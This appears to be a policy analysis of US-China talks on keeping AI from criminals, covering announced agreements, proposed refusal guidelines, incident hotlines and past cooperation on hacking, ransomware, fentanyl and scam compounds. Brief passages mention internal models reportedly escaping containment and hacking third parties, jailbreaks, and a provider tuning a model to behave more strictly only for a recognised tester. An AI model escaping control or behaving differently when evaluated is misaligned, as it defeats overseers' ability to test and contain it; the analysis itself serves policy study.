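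Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. The agreement would extend the Lima affirmation from nuclear weapons to other major operations, but it too would restrain only governments, not criminals.

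Six months after promising a protocol to keep models from non-state actors, Bessent no longer presented an agreement with China as the main answer to cyberattacks. He said the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead.

It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue held its own session in November. After the New York talks, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. By 17 November, the day before the leaders' summit opened, the governments had not announced a separate date. AsiaOne and BigGo Finance describe a conversation between the two presidents but do not mention a meeting of officials on AI. The governments may count that conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

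Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. The unfinished business that AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about trade: the planned tariff cuts and whether a tariff truce that expires in January will continue. BigGo Finance, however, reported that the leaders had already agreed in Shenzhen to keep the truce. The truce matters for AI too, because the Dialogue began as part of the trade talks and might not survive if those talks collapse.

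### What exists in December 2026

Since May, officials have announced six arrangements or understandings on AI, and the September statements contain two of them.

| Subject | What officials announced | What the September statements contain | What is known to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on non-state actors | Bessent, 14 May: the two countries would set one up | Nothing in either AI passage | Nothing |
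| AI Dialogue | China, 19 May: the leaders had agreed to launch it | Both governments confirm it | One session, on 20 September; a separate November session is unconfirmed |
| Incident channel | Bessent, 20 September: the United States had proposed a notification mechanism | Both governments agree to establish it | No public sign that it is working; staffing and threshold unknown |
| Exchange of practices for testing models | Bessent, 10 November: he expected it to happen | Nothing in either AI passage | Nothing |
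| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, 19 November: both leaders favoured them | Nothing; Trump spoke of them two months later | Nothing; Trump gave no definition |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November: both leaders had agreed to it | Nothing; in 2024 the White House announced a narrower affirmation on nuclear weapons | No known means of checking |

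## What could a US-China arrangement contain?

The September statements leave open what, if anything, the AI Dialogue should do about criminals. The most detailed suggestions came from Chan in February 2026, three months before Bessent announced his protocol. In an essay for the Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing, Chan proposed that the two countries agree on common guidelines for deploying models, share information about people who misuse them, and set up emergency lines. Only the emergency lines have an official counterpart so far, the incident channel.

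### Common guidelines

The guidelines would include limits on what a model may produce about hacking, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Officials would list the uses that both countries consider high-risk and agree on how a model should respond to requests for help with them. Each government would then have to get its own companies to comply. If this worked, a criminal whom an American model refused to help would also be refused by a Chinese one.

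The two governments have very different means of making companies comply. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing. The American executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the benchmark for deciding which models qualify is classified, because publishing it could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. American officials therefore couldn't propose it as a shared benchmark, and would have to write another that they were willing to show Beijing.

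Chan's proposal had become more modest by the May summit. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* quotes him as hoping for "nonbinding safety guidelines" and the sharing of "limited information" about misuse. In his reply to Chan's essay, Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supported the measures but doubted they would be enough while the major powers were using advanced technology against each other.

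Qi gave three conditions for such cooperation to be feasible. It should focus on specific dangers, such as AI-enabled intrusions or the design of pathogens, and leave political values aside. It should proceed in small, separate steps, so that officials can test and adjust an arrangement without exposing much. And it should not hold back lawful development or widen the technological gap between countries. An agreement by both sides to refuse to help people make nerve agents probably meets all three conditions. A general limit on releasing strong open-weight models would be hard to reconcile with the third, since many poorer countries rely on those models and China has built much of its AI industry around them.

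### How much does the weakest model matter?

An invented example shows why Chan wants common guidelines. Suppose an attacker sends the same harmful request to ten equally capable models. Nine of them comply 1 per cent of the time and the tenth complies 60 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.99⁹ × 0.4, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one complies is about 63 per cent.

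| Change | Each of the nine complies | The tenth complies | At least one complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 60% | 63% |
| Tighten the nine | 0.1% | 60% | 60% |
| Tighten the tenth | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Tighten all ten | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

Making the nine careful models ten times as strict lowers the attacker's chance by only three percentage points, while bringing the tenth up to their existing standard lowers it by more than 50. If the nine were American and the tenth Chinese, the United States would gain far more from one Chinese company changing its practice than from any further rule at home.

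Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the models fail independently, which is unlikely, because a jailbreak that works on one model may also work on others. But tightening the tenth model still helps more than tightening the other nine, however the failures are related. The attacker's chance of success is at least the rate for the weakest model and at most the sum of all ten rates. That range is 60 to 69 per cent at the start, 60 to 61 per cent after tightening the nine, and 1 to 10 per cent after tightening the tenth.

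The table also assumes one attempt per model. If each model fails to refuse 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who rewords the request and makes ten independent attempts on each of ten models again has a 63 per cent chance of success. Common rules on refusals would therefore do little against a patient attacker unless providers also noticed the repeated attempts and closed the account.

The assumption that matters most for policy is that all ten models are equally capable. If the tenth model were too weak to help, the attacker would have about a 9 per cent chance with the other nine, and tightening those nine would cut it to about 1 per cent. This is roughly the situation in the months after an American company releases a new hosted model, before open-weight models catch up. During that time, one country's restrictions can work quite well without an agreement.

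It may also be impossible to lower the tenth model's rate if its weights are already public. Common guidelines could do much more about an unreleased model, or one that runs only on its developer's computers.

### Sharing what providers know about attackers

Chan proposes that the two countries share descriptions of what suspects tried to do with a model, examples of their prompts and the model's answers, patterns in their behaviour, their likely aims and possibly their names. If a gang starts planning an intrusion with an American-hosted model, is refused, and finishes the work with a Chinese one, each provider has only part of the evidence, and neither part may look serious enough to report.

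Sharing such records could also leak intelligence. A prompt that triggered an alarm reveals something about what the alarm detects, and the government receiving the record may employ the suspect. For example, sending Beijing the account details of the suspected Chinese state hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 would have revealed how much the company knew. Chinese officials would have similar worries about American agencies. Washington might also find political dissidents on a Chinese list of threat actors.

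The two sides could reduce these risks by first sharing information about jailbreaks and other techniques rather than about people. Sharing a description of a technique does not lead to arrests, but they could pass names to the police, one investigation at a time. Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

Companies could also do most of this themselves, each policing its own service and sharing threat data with the others. They see the misuse first, and they have some experience sharing safeguards. The Asia Society paper describes how the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic developed classifiers to detect dangerous nuclear requests. Other developers are now getting the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

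Extending such sharing to Chinese laboratories would be much harder. The methods that detect criminals' bulk accounts also detect accounts opened to distil a model, so an American company would be unlikely to explain them to a competitor it suspects of copying. Self-policing would also leave each company to decide whether to publish its model's weights.

### What could an emergency line settle?

Chan's third measure is a set of formal and informal emergency lines, which officials would also use for regular exchanges in quiet periods. His main example is a false-flag attack, which is disguised as the work of another country.

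Suppose a gang in a third country wants to extort money from an American company that processes card payments. It uses a stolen card to rent a server in Shanghai, runs a downloaded Chinese model on it, writes its code comments in Chinese and works during Beijing office hours. Payments begin to fail late one evening in New York. By two in the morning, investigators have traced the traffic to Shanghai and found the comments. American officials already suspect Beijing of breaking into American infrastructure, so a Chinese state attack is a reasonable first guess. Some of them want to strike back at Chinese networks.

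An American official calls the Chinese contact and gives the server's address and the times of the attack. The Chinese side can find out which company owns the server, tell the company to disconnect it and keep the records, and check whether the same tool is attacking Chinese banks. Disconnecting the server is probably the most useful response, because the Americans can see for themselves that the traffic has stopped.

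A denial is worth much less, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. The official answering the phone may not know what Chinese intelligence agencies are doing. The rental records might be forged, and even genuine ones would lead only to the owner of the stolen card. Finding the gang could take weeks and would require help from the country where its members live. But the call might persuade Washington to wait a day before retaliating, which could be enough to prevent a serious mistake.

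Not every proposed channel would handle a false-flag attack. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a voluntary line for sharing technical facts, where officials would not discuss who was responsible or exchange intelligence. Clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to a state would be handled elsewhere. This should keep accusations from crowding the line, but a successful false-flag attack looks like a hostile act by a state, so it would be excluded too. The channel would help only if officials called before deciding whom to blame, so the procedure should probably require them to report the facts first.

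A hotline would also need to work quickly. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Elmgren and Koh, and China left calls on another hotline unanswered after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. Elmgren and Koh recommend having civilian agencies host the line and using it often for routine matters. The State Department could run the American end with CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, and China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests starting smaller, with a named emergency contact in each relevant agency.

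### Comparing practices without bargaining

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular talks in which, at least for now, neither government would ask the other for anything. Technical experts from both governments would discuss hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and errors by AI systems that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. They would compare ways of testing models before release and of reducing the risks they found. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to give up open models.

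Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls his similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would take precautions in its own interest, and talks would help it choose better ones. He does not expect the two sides to trust each other, but he thinks a conversation between specialists can reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, which is useful even if it guarantees nothing. In another piece, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he argues that domestic measures matter more for now than anything the two governments might sign.

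Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's weakening of Kimi K3.1 Pro are some evidence that Chinese companies will take precautions without an agreement. Elmgren and Koh add that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But both companies' precautions were modest. Companies and governments acting in parallel seem to take only the precautions they can take without falling behind, which may be much weaker than the ones their neighbours need.

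Even a modest exchange could help a competitor. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that many safety techniques can also make a model more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, can teach it to refuse dangerous requests but also makes it more useful in general.

Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even an adversary should probably have it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the rule helps in deciding what to share. A filter that recognises requests for nerve agents would do little to improve a rival's model. A set of realistic hacking exercises with automatic scoring is much riskier to share, because a developer can use it to train a model to hack better. Officials could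 still describe how they design such exercises and what result would worry them, without sharing the exercises themselves.

The decision to leave open models off the agenda is harder to defend, because in the arithmetic above nearly all the attacker's success comes from the weakest model, and in late 2026 that is likely to be one that anyone can download. MacCarthy and Schonander reason that Beijing would treat any pressure on this point as an attempt to weaken its industry, and they note that Washington encourages open models too. Both points are fair, and their design does allow experts to discuss how to make open models more secure. The experts could discuss, for example, how to test a model after somebody has removed its refusals, and a shared answer might influence what companies publish.

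Bessent planned to use the November talks to exchange best practices for testing models, which was close to what MacCarthy, Schonander and Sheehan propose. He also left room for more. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports him saying that advances in AI would create a need "to engage in new areas of risk management".

### Red lines

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the governments to go further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism", through which the two countries would also define red lines. These would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biological dangers, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models, and use by third parties, including non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is unrealistic until the two sides rebuild a minimum of trust.

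The item on non-state actors comes closest to what Bessent promised in May. To be useful, a red line would have to specify what a government must do when someone crosses it. For example, each government might promise to investigate anyone on its territory within a day of the other reporting that they were using AI to attack a hospital. Declaring such attacks unacceptable would add very little, because they are already crimes in both countries.

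Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, similarly suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and an agreement on which kinds of infrastructure to protect, so interest in red lines extends beyond Washington. But both governments also hack. A list that covered their own agencies would restrict operations they value, and they would have trouble checking each other's compliance. If the list covered only criminals, it would be easier to sign, but either government could excuse an operation by blaming it on a gang.

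The Asia Society paper suggests that biological and nuclear dangers could be the most workable topics for early talks, because neither government wants third parties to gain such capabilities, whereas Chinese operations against American infrastructure make cyber talks particularly sensitive. But nearly all the known criminal use of frontier AI involves hacking and fraud. The two governments could therefore make progress on biological weapons without affecting the crimes that the agencies mainly warned about in the autumn of 2026.

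The most ambitious proposals concern the pace of AI development. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two countries to use their September meeting to start giving safety work time to keep up with new models. Its concerns included recent cases in which companies' internal models had escaped containment and hacked third parties. Slower development would also give defenders more time to prepare for criminals. Unlike Chan's measures, however, it would require both governments to restrain their own leading companies.

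### Who would do the work?

A dialogue can fail because the wrong people attend. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the weak result in Geneva in 2024 on the United States sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society paper, by contrast, describes both delegations as coming from general diplomatic and security offices that lacked technical capacity and had no authority over frontier models. Both accounts suggest sending people who understand the models along with people who can make decisions.

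It is not clear that either country has an office with both the expertise and the authority, a problem the Asia Society paper calls the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can't stop a release, and in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency has expertise and influence, but as a spy agency it is an awkward partner for talks with Beijing. Bessent has the president's confidence but a small staff. China also divides the subject among many agencies, none of which has clear authority to judge the risks of a frontier model.

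Bessent and He Lifeng could agree to exchange warnings about any model with dangerous hacking skills. Somebody would still have to decide which skills were dangerous, test each new model for them and have the authority to send the warning. Without such people, the leaders would have created what the Asia Society paper would call a channel but no process.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a coordinating group to oversee smaller groups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. They would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write the procedure for reporting incidents, and meet after an incident to review it. The proposal is modeled on existing talks in which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea. Including companies would also fill a gap in the official plans. However,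 Sheehan points out that Washington can't choose who represents China, so the United States might send engineers while China sends trade negotiators.

### The case against talking

The main American argument against early negotiations comes from Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the May summit, he argued that Beijing would not accept meaningful limits, or keep to them, while it believed it could catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander present him as wanting the dialogue to aim for limits on both countries' AI, but his essay puts those limits much later.

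McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if a non-state actor used AI to make a biological weapon, and that such dangers will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks China's government worries more about falling behind, and uses safety talks to seek relief from chip controls. He says that in Geneva the Chinese delegates complained about those controls while the Americans tried to discuss shared risks. He would close every loophole in the controls. He thinks this could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, which would give China a strong reason to accept limits on both sides and make it fear being caught if it cheated.

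An 18-month lead would also help against criminals if open-weight models fell equally far behind. Defenders would then have more than three times as long to prepare as they had before Kimi caught up with Mythos 5. But the measured gap in hacking ability was about five months in December 2026, so the conditions McGuire is waiting for seem further away than when he wrote. Chip controls also have no effect on Chinese models that are already public.

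McGuire would accept a narrow dialogue on safety as long as it did not cover export controls, and Sheehan would walk away if China offered safety measures in exchange for chips. The two disagree mainly about what China will do without further pressure. Sheehan thinks self-interest will lead China to make its models safer and that talks can help. McGuire expects China to put the race with the United States first. The precautions that Z.ai and Moonshot took are only weak evidence for Sheehan's view, because neither company gave up much by taking them.

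Members of Congress are also divided, and not along party lines. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and said a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to talks but wanted details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials saw talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials are presumably aware of this argument, which gives them a reason to disclose less.

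Chinese experts have their own complaints. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao objects to viewing every question of AI governance through "technological containment". Her September article gives the example of Washington asking for cooperation on frontier risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and adds that Bessent himself had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. She also criticises Beijing for calling for serious technical talks without saying publicly what it wants from them, which leaves the Americans to write most of the agenda.

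Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Officials whose government has just been punished have little freedom to cooperate. But such a pause is very close to what American sceptics fear, since Beijing could use a series of meetings to hold off controls.

Washington did not observe any such pause in November, when it announced its rule on rented chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The meeting still went ahead, and Xi used it to call for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) nonetheless thought the new curbs would strain relations. A brief pause before a technical meeting might be a reasonable courtesy. But if the pause lasted a month and also applied to leaders'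 meetings, the four meetings that Trump and Xi planned for 2026 would have ruled out new controls for a third of the year.

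## Can rival states cooperate against criminals?

Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation between the United States and China, and thinks the main obstacles are political rather than technical. There is some evidence to test this view, because governments that distrust each other have worked together against hackers, drug suppliers and fraud gangs. Four attempts since 2015 each had some visible result, but none solved the problem, and disputes unrelated to crime interrupted two of them.

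### The Obama-Xi agreement on hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made two promises about hacking. The better-known one was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of business secrets to help its own companies. The second is closer to what an AI arrangement would need. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), each country would promptly answer the other's requests about malicious cyber activity, help investigate cybercrime coming from its territory, and report back on the results. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, and a hotline would handle stalled cases.

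The governments did hold the talks, and Carrier Management (2016) reported that a second round had gone well by June 2016, though an American official said Washington was still assessing China's compliance. But the fact sheet did not provide for publishing response times, the measure the governments had chosen, so outsiders could not use them to judge the promise about criminals.

The promise about business secrets was easier to check, because private security companies investigate break-ins for the victims. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 intrusions by 72 suspected China-based groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The sharp fall in intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* puts active operations against American business secrets at more than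 60 in 2013 and just over 30 by early 2015. After the agreement, they fell from about two dozen to a handful, so more than half of the decline came before it.

FireEye attributes the change to several causes, including Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese officers in 2014, and just before the summit newspapers reported that it was planning sanctions. The agreement may have added to this pressure, or Beijing may have received credit for a change it was already making.

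FireEye's count also leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed. Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* points out that the hackers may have become stealthier or moved to other targets. The security company Kaspersky saw Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly triple in the first seven months of 2016. The promise held for about three years at best. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, of the US National Security Agency, said he thought China was violating the agreement, although attacks had dropped dramatically (South China Morning Post, *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*).

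### The REvil arrests

REvil, a ransomware gang, attacked companies around the world, many of them American. In June 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin set up an experts' group on ransomware, through which American officials gave Moscow information about particular people in Russia. The two countries also resumed work under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance that had been practically frozen for years, according to PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*.

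On 14 January 2022 Russia arrested 14 suspects and seized cash and 20 expensive cars. An American official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) that one of the suspects was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and that Washington expected Russia to prosecute. There was no prospect of an American trial because the two countries have no extradition treaty.

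Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks later, and the experts' group stopped meeting. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted the security official Oleg Khramov as saying Washington had closed the channel unilaterally. By May, Russian prosecutors could accuse the suspects only of using card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports*. Russian officials blamed the Americans for withholding evidence. Oleg Shakirov, a Moscow analyst, told CyberScoop that the explanation might look like an excuse but was not surprising, since the police needed evidence from victims, who were abroad.

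CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* reports that four members received sentences of between four and a half and six years in October 2024. Four more admitted guilt and got five years, but the court released them in June 2025 because of time already spent in custody. The charges over attacks on foreign companies had not progressed. The cooperation lasted about eight months, and judging it by the arrests alone would greatly overrate it. In December 2025 Khramov said cooperation could resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted (Interfax (2025)).

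### Fentanyl and its ingredients

In 2019 China put all substances related to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, under control as a class, defining them by chemical structure rather than listing each one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), China had been the source of 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017, but after the change American officials detected almost none coming directly from China. The trade continued through Mexican gangs, which bought precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, from Chinese suppliers and made the drug themselves.

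China ended cooperation on drugs with the United States in August 2022, in retaliation for a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House. The cooperation resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, when Washington lifted sanctions on a Chinese forensic institute. In Brookings' *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* (2024), Vanda Felbab-Brown argues that Beijing uses such cooperation to improve the wider relationship and is therefore likely to withdraw it again in a crisis.

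The renewed cooperation has survived a change of American president and a tariff war. In November 2025 China began requiring licences to export 13 precursors to North America, and it added three more after the May 2026 summit. Officials from both countries met in Colorado in February 2026, and DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People’s Republic of China Hold Bilateral* (2026) lists prosecutors, customs officers and financial supervisors among the participants. In May, China announced the arrest of two Chinese and three American suspects in a joint case (China Daily (2026)).

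Enforcement is harder to see than new rules. In *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) told Congress to look for refused export licences, seizures, prosecutions, closed firms and blocked payments, and found little public evidence of sustained use of any of these. Her best example of enforcement is Hubei Aoks, a chemical company that American prosecutors charged in 2024. China's police ministry told the prosecutors that it had taken parallel action, including arrests and the company's dissolution.

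China's controls may have helped, but American death figures aren't enough to tell how much. Deaths from synthetic opioids peaked in the year to June 2023 and had fallen by 52 per cent, to about 37,400, in 2025. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) suggested that a disruption in supply, possibly tied to Chinese government actions, explained much of the early fall. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this claim. If supply drove deaths, deaths should have risen when the drug became purer. But between July 2022 and September 2023 measured purity doubled while the death rate fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest and 20 per cent in the Northeast. Consumer price inflation, which can't cause overdoses the way purity can, followed deaths more closely than purity did.

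The effect of an AI agreement could be similarly hard to measure. If AI-assisted thefts fell afterward, the cause might be better software repairs or a change in criminals' habits. The 2019 controls also suggest writing restrictions to cover any model with a given dangerous ability, because a list of named models would be out of date as soon as somebody published an altered copy. Even then, criminals might look for substitutes, as the drug suppliers did.

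### The scam compounds

Scam compounds are guarded sites, many of them in Myanmar and Cambodia, where gangs make workers defraud people online. Some workers come willingly, but traffickers have tricked or forced many others. China has pressed its neighbours to close the sites. This effort has involved more force and more arrests than the other cases.

In northern Myanmar, Beijing tacitly supported an alliance of insurgents, which led to the arrest of the families running the compounds, according to Sahara Reporters' *China Executes 11 Members Of Myanmar ‘Mafia’ Family* (2026). In 2025, Chinese courts sentenced over 41,000 people whom the authorities had brought back from the area, according to the state media account in TRT World's *China jails 41,000 and executes 16 in sweeping telecom fraud crackdown* (2026). Further south, around the town of Myawaddy, China began a joint operation with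 Myanmar and Thailand in February 2025. The operation had returned more than 7,600 suspects to China when The Standard published *952 fraud suspects repatriated from Myanmar 494 buildings razed*, and had demolished over 630 buildings by February 2026 (CGTN's *China repatriates suspects after Myawaddy telecom fraud den cleanup* (2026)).

Outsiders can use satellite images to check whether a building is gone, but the gangs can move to another one. In June 2026 an aid network counted more than 5,300 people still trapped at four places in territory that a Myanmar militia controls, according to Reuters' *Over 5,000 People Trapped in Myanmar Scam Centers Near Thai Border* (2026). Peng's *Checkpoints, conflict and scam logistics* (2026) links the survival of the Myawaddy route to militia protection.

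The governments had strong reasons of their own to act. In January 2026, China executed eleven members and associates of the Ming family, which had committed its crimes against Chinese citizens, according to JURIST's *China executes 11 gang members linked to Myanmar scam compounds* (2026). Thailand stepped up its help after stories of kidnapped workers frightened away Chinese tourists, as Khaosod English's *China Starts Third Repatriation of Scam Suspects From Thai-Myanmar Border* (2025) reports. China is also far more powerful than Myanmar or Thailand. The case is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would pursue a gang in China that robbed only Americans, or that Washington could make it do so.

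### When the state shelters the criminal

All four cases depend on a government that wants the criminals caught, or can be persuaded to want it. Russia is more selective. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) argues that Moscow has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. After European police began a campaign against ransomware in 2024, Russian police raided Cryptex and UAPS, two services that moved criminals' money, but took no visible action against several leading members of the Trickbot gang who were on the European Union's most-wanted list. Leaked chats suggest that some members of Trickbot and its offshoot Conti had contacts in Russian intelligence, and that in one case they gave military intelligence a list to review. Recorded Future calls some of this evidence anecdotal, but it fits the pattern of arrests.

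A government in this position could sign a pledge to keep AI from criminals and even arrest some, but it would choose those it found least useful and let the others keep operating. It could also recruit the people it arrested. A lawyer in the REvil case proposed releasing the suspects to help the security services against Ukrainian hackers, though Shakirov warned against reading this as official policy.

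North Korea goes further, because the state itself commits the theft. The FBI held it responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A ban on giving AI to non-state actors would not cover these state hackers. North Korea is also not a party to the US-China talks, but its hackers depend on people in other countries. In 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens with laundering over $100 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. The United States and China could act against such helpers on their own territory without North Korea's cooperation.

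The wording of a promise can close part of this gap. The 2015 agreement covered malicious activity "emanating from their territory", whoever was behind it. If an AI arrangement used the same test, the country receiving a complaint would have to stop the attack even if the two sides disagreed about whether the attacker was a criminal, a contractor or a spy. The ban on "knowingly" supporting theft is much harder to enforce, because the accuser has to prove what the other government knew. The 72 groups FireEye followed included government hackers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and even criminals, and FireEye often could not tell who was directing them.

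A territorial test would also cover the two governments' own hackers. If the governments exempted espionage, a gang sheltered by one of them could claim the exemption.

### What could the two sides check?

In his reply to Chan, O'Hanlon argues that AI and microbiology will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers and biological laboratories "lack the large, distinctive physical footprints" that make arms control easier. He notes that governments have never agreed on how to verify the treaty that bans biological weapons. He does not think the task is hopeless, and suggests screening the customers of companies that make genetic material and relying partly on "societal verification" of what leading scientists do.

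His argument is right about criminals, whose rented servers look like any others. It is less convincing about developers, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, though a satellite image of the building would not show what the model can do or who is using it. Inspectors need evidence that separates forbidden conduct from ordinary conduct, and physical size does not determine whether they can get it. Precursor chemicals are shipped across borders in drums, but inspectors still struggle with them because most have lawful uses. Hacking leaves no factory to photograph, yet FireEye could measure a decline by looking at the victims' networks. An AI arrangement could also produce some evidence of this kind.

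Testing is the most promising source of evidence. Suppose both countries promised that their hosted models would comply with fewer than 1 per cent of requests for help with a certain kind of attack, and a tester sent 300 varied requests to a model, which refused them all. A model that complied with 1 per cent of such requests would refuse all 300 only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result would provide little evidence of how the model would respond to a skilled attacker with a new jailbreak, and a company that recognised the tester's account could make the model stricter for that account alone. Testers could avoid being recognised by posing as ordinary customers, but identity checks are meant to stop people from doing that.

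Although open-weight models are the hardest to control, they are also the easiest to inspect, and British and American institutes already test Chinese ones without needing Beijing's permission. Chinese testers cannot download the leading American models, and providers may block their accounts. Parallel testing would therefore give Washington much more information than it gave Beijing, unless American companies offered supervised access. This could be a serious objection for a Chinese government that suspects the talks are meant to hold it back.

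Published safeguards are weaker evidence, because a company can describe a filter and then switch it off. They are still useful if they include something testable, such as a promise to wait two weeks before publishing weights. The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its test report before release and hand over the report later. This would prove that the report existed before release, but not that the tests were good.

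For requests about accounts, each government could record when it asked, when it got an answer and what happened next. Both sides would hold matching records, so neither could easily misreport its average response time. But a quick reply may still be useless, and "we found nothing" is hard to disprove. Each government could therefore include some requests to which it already knows the answer. If American investigators had independent proof that an attacker used a particular Chinese account, and China replied that the account didn't exist, they would have good reason to doubt its other replies.

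Response time to an alert is the easiest thing to check, because officials can make test calls at odd hours. The Chinese military failed to respond to several tests of its hotline with the Pentagon, according to an analysis quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red CyberPhone* (2015). Officials could publish the results of tests on the AI incident channel without revealing secrets. But answering a call is only the first step in cooperation, and the REvil case shows that later steps can fall far short.

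Private companies could again supply evidence that neither government controls. Lawfare published an argument that security firms encouraged compliance with the 2015 agreement by showing both sides that it was working. Such firms could now report which AI models they find on attackers' servers. If one country's models made up a smaller share than before, its developers might have improved their safeguards, or a competitor might only have cut its prices.

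### Which features went with success?

| Case | Did the crime hurt the country that had to act? | How long cooperation lasted | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama-Xi agreement | Hardly; its companies could gain from the theft | About three years before the US alleged violations | Intrusions that security firms found |
| REvil | Hardly; the victims were abroad | About eight months | Arrests and, years later, sentences |
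| Fentanyl | Hardly; the deaths were in North America | 2019 to August 2022, and again since November 2023 | New rules and a few joint cases |
| Scam compounds | Yes; China lost money and Thailand lost tourists | Since February 2025 around Myawaddy | Demolished buildings, and people still trapped |

The most arrests came where the government making them had its own interest in stopping the crime. Governments with less at stake acted when another government offered or threatened something. In 2015 this was the threat of sanctions, and over fentanyl it was the lifting of sanctions and later tariffs. That kind of cooperation lasts only as long as the bargain does. Specific requests also seem to help. Russia arrested people the United States had identified, and China dissolved a company the United States had charged.

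Four cases cannot establish any of this. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. The REvil case had named suspects, a presidential channel and quick arrests, and cooperation still collapsed. Governments also chose to publicise these cases, so they leave out unanswered requests and perhaps some quiet successes. Nobody can say how much difference the 2015 agreement made, because nobody knows what China would have done without it.

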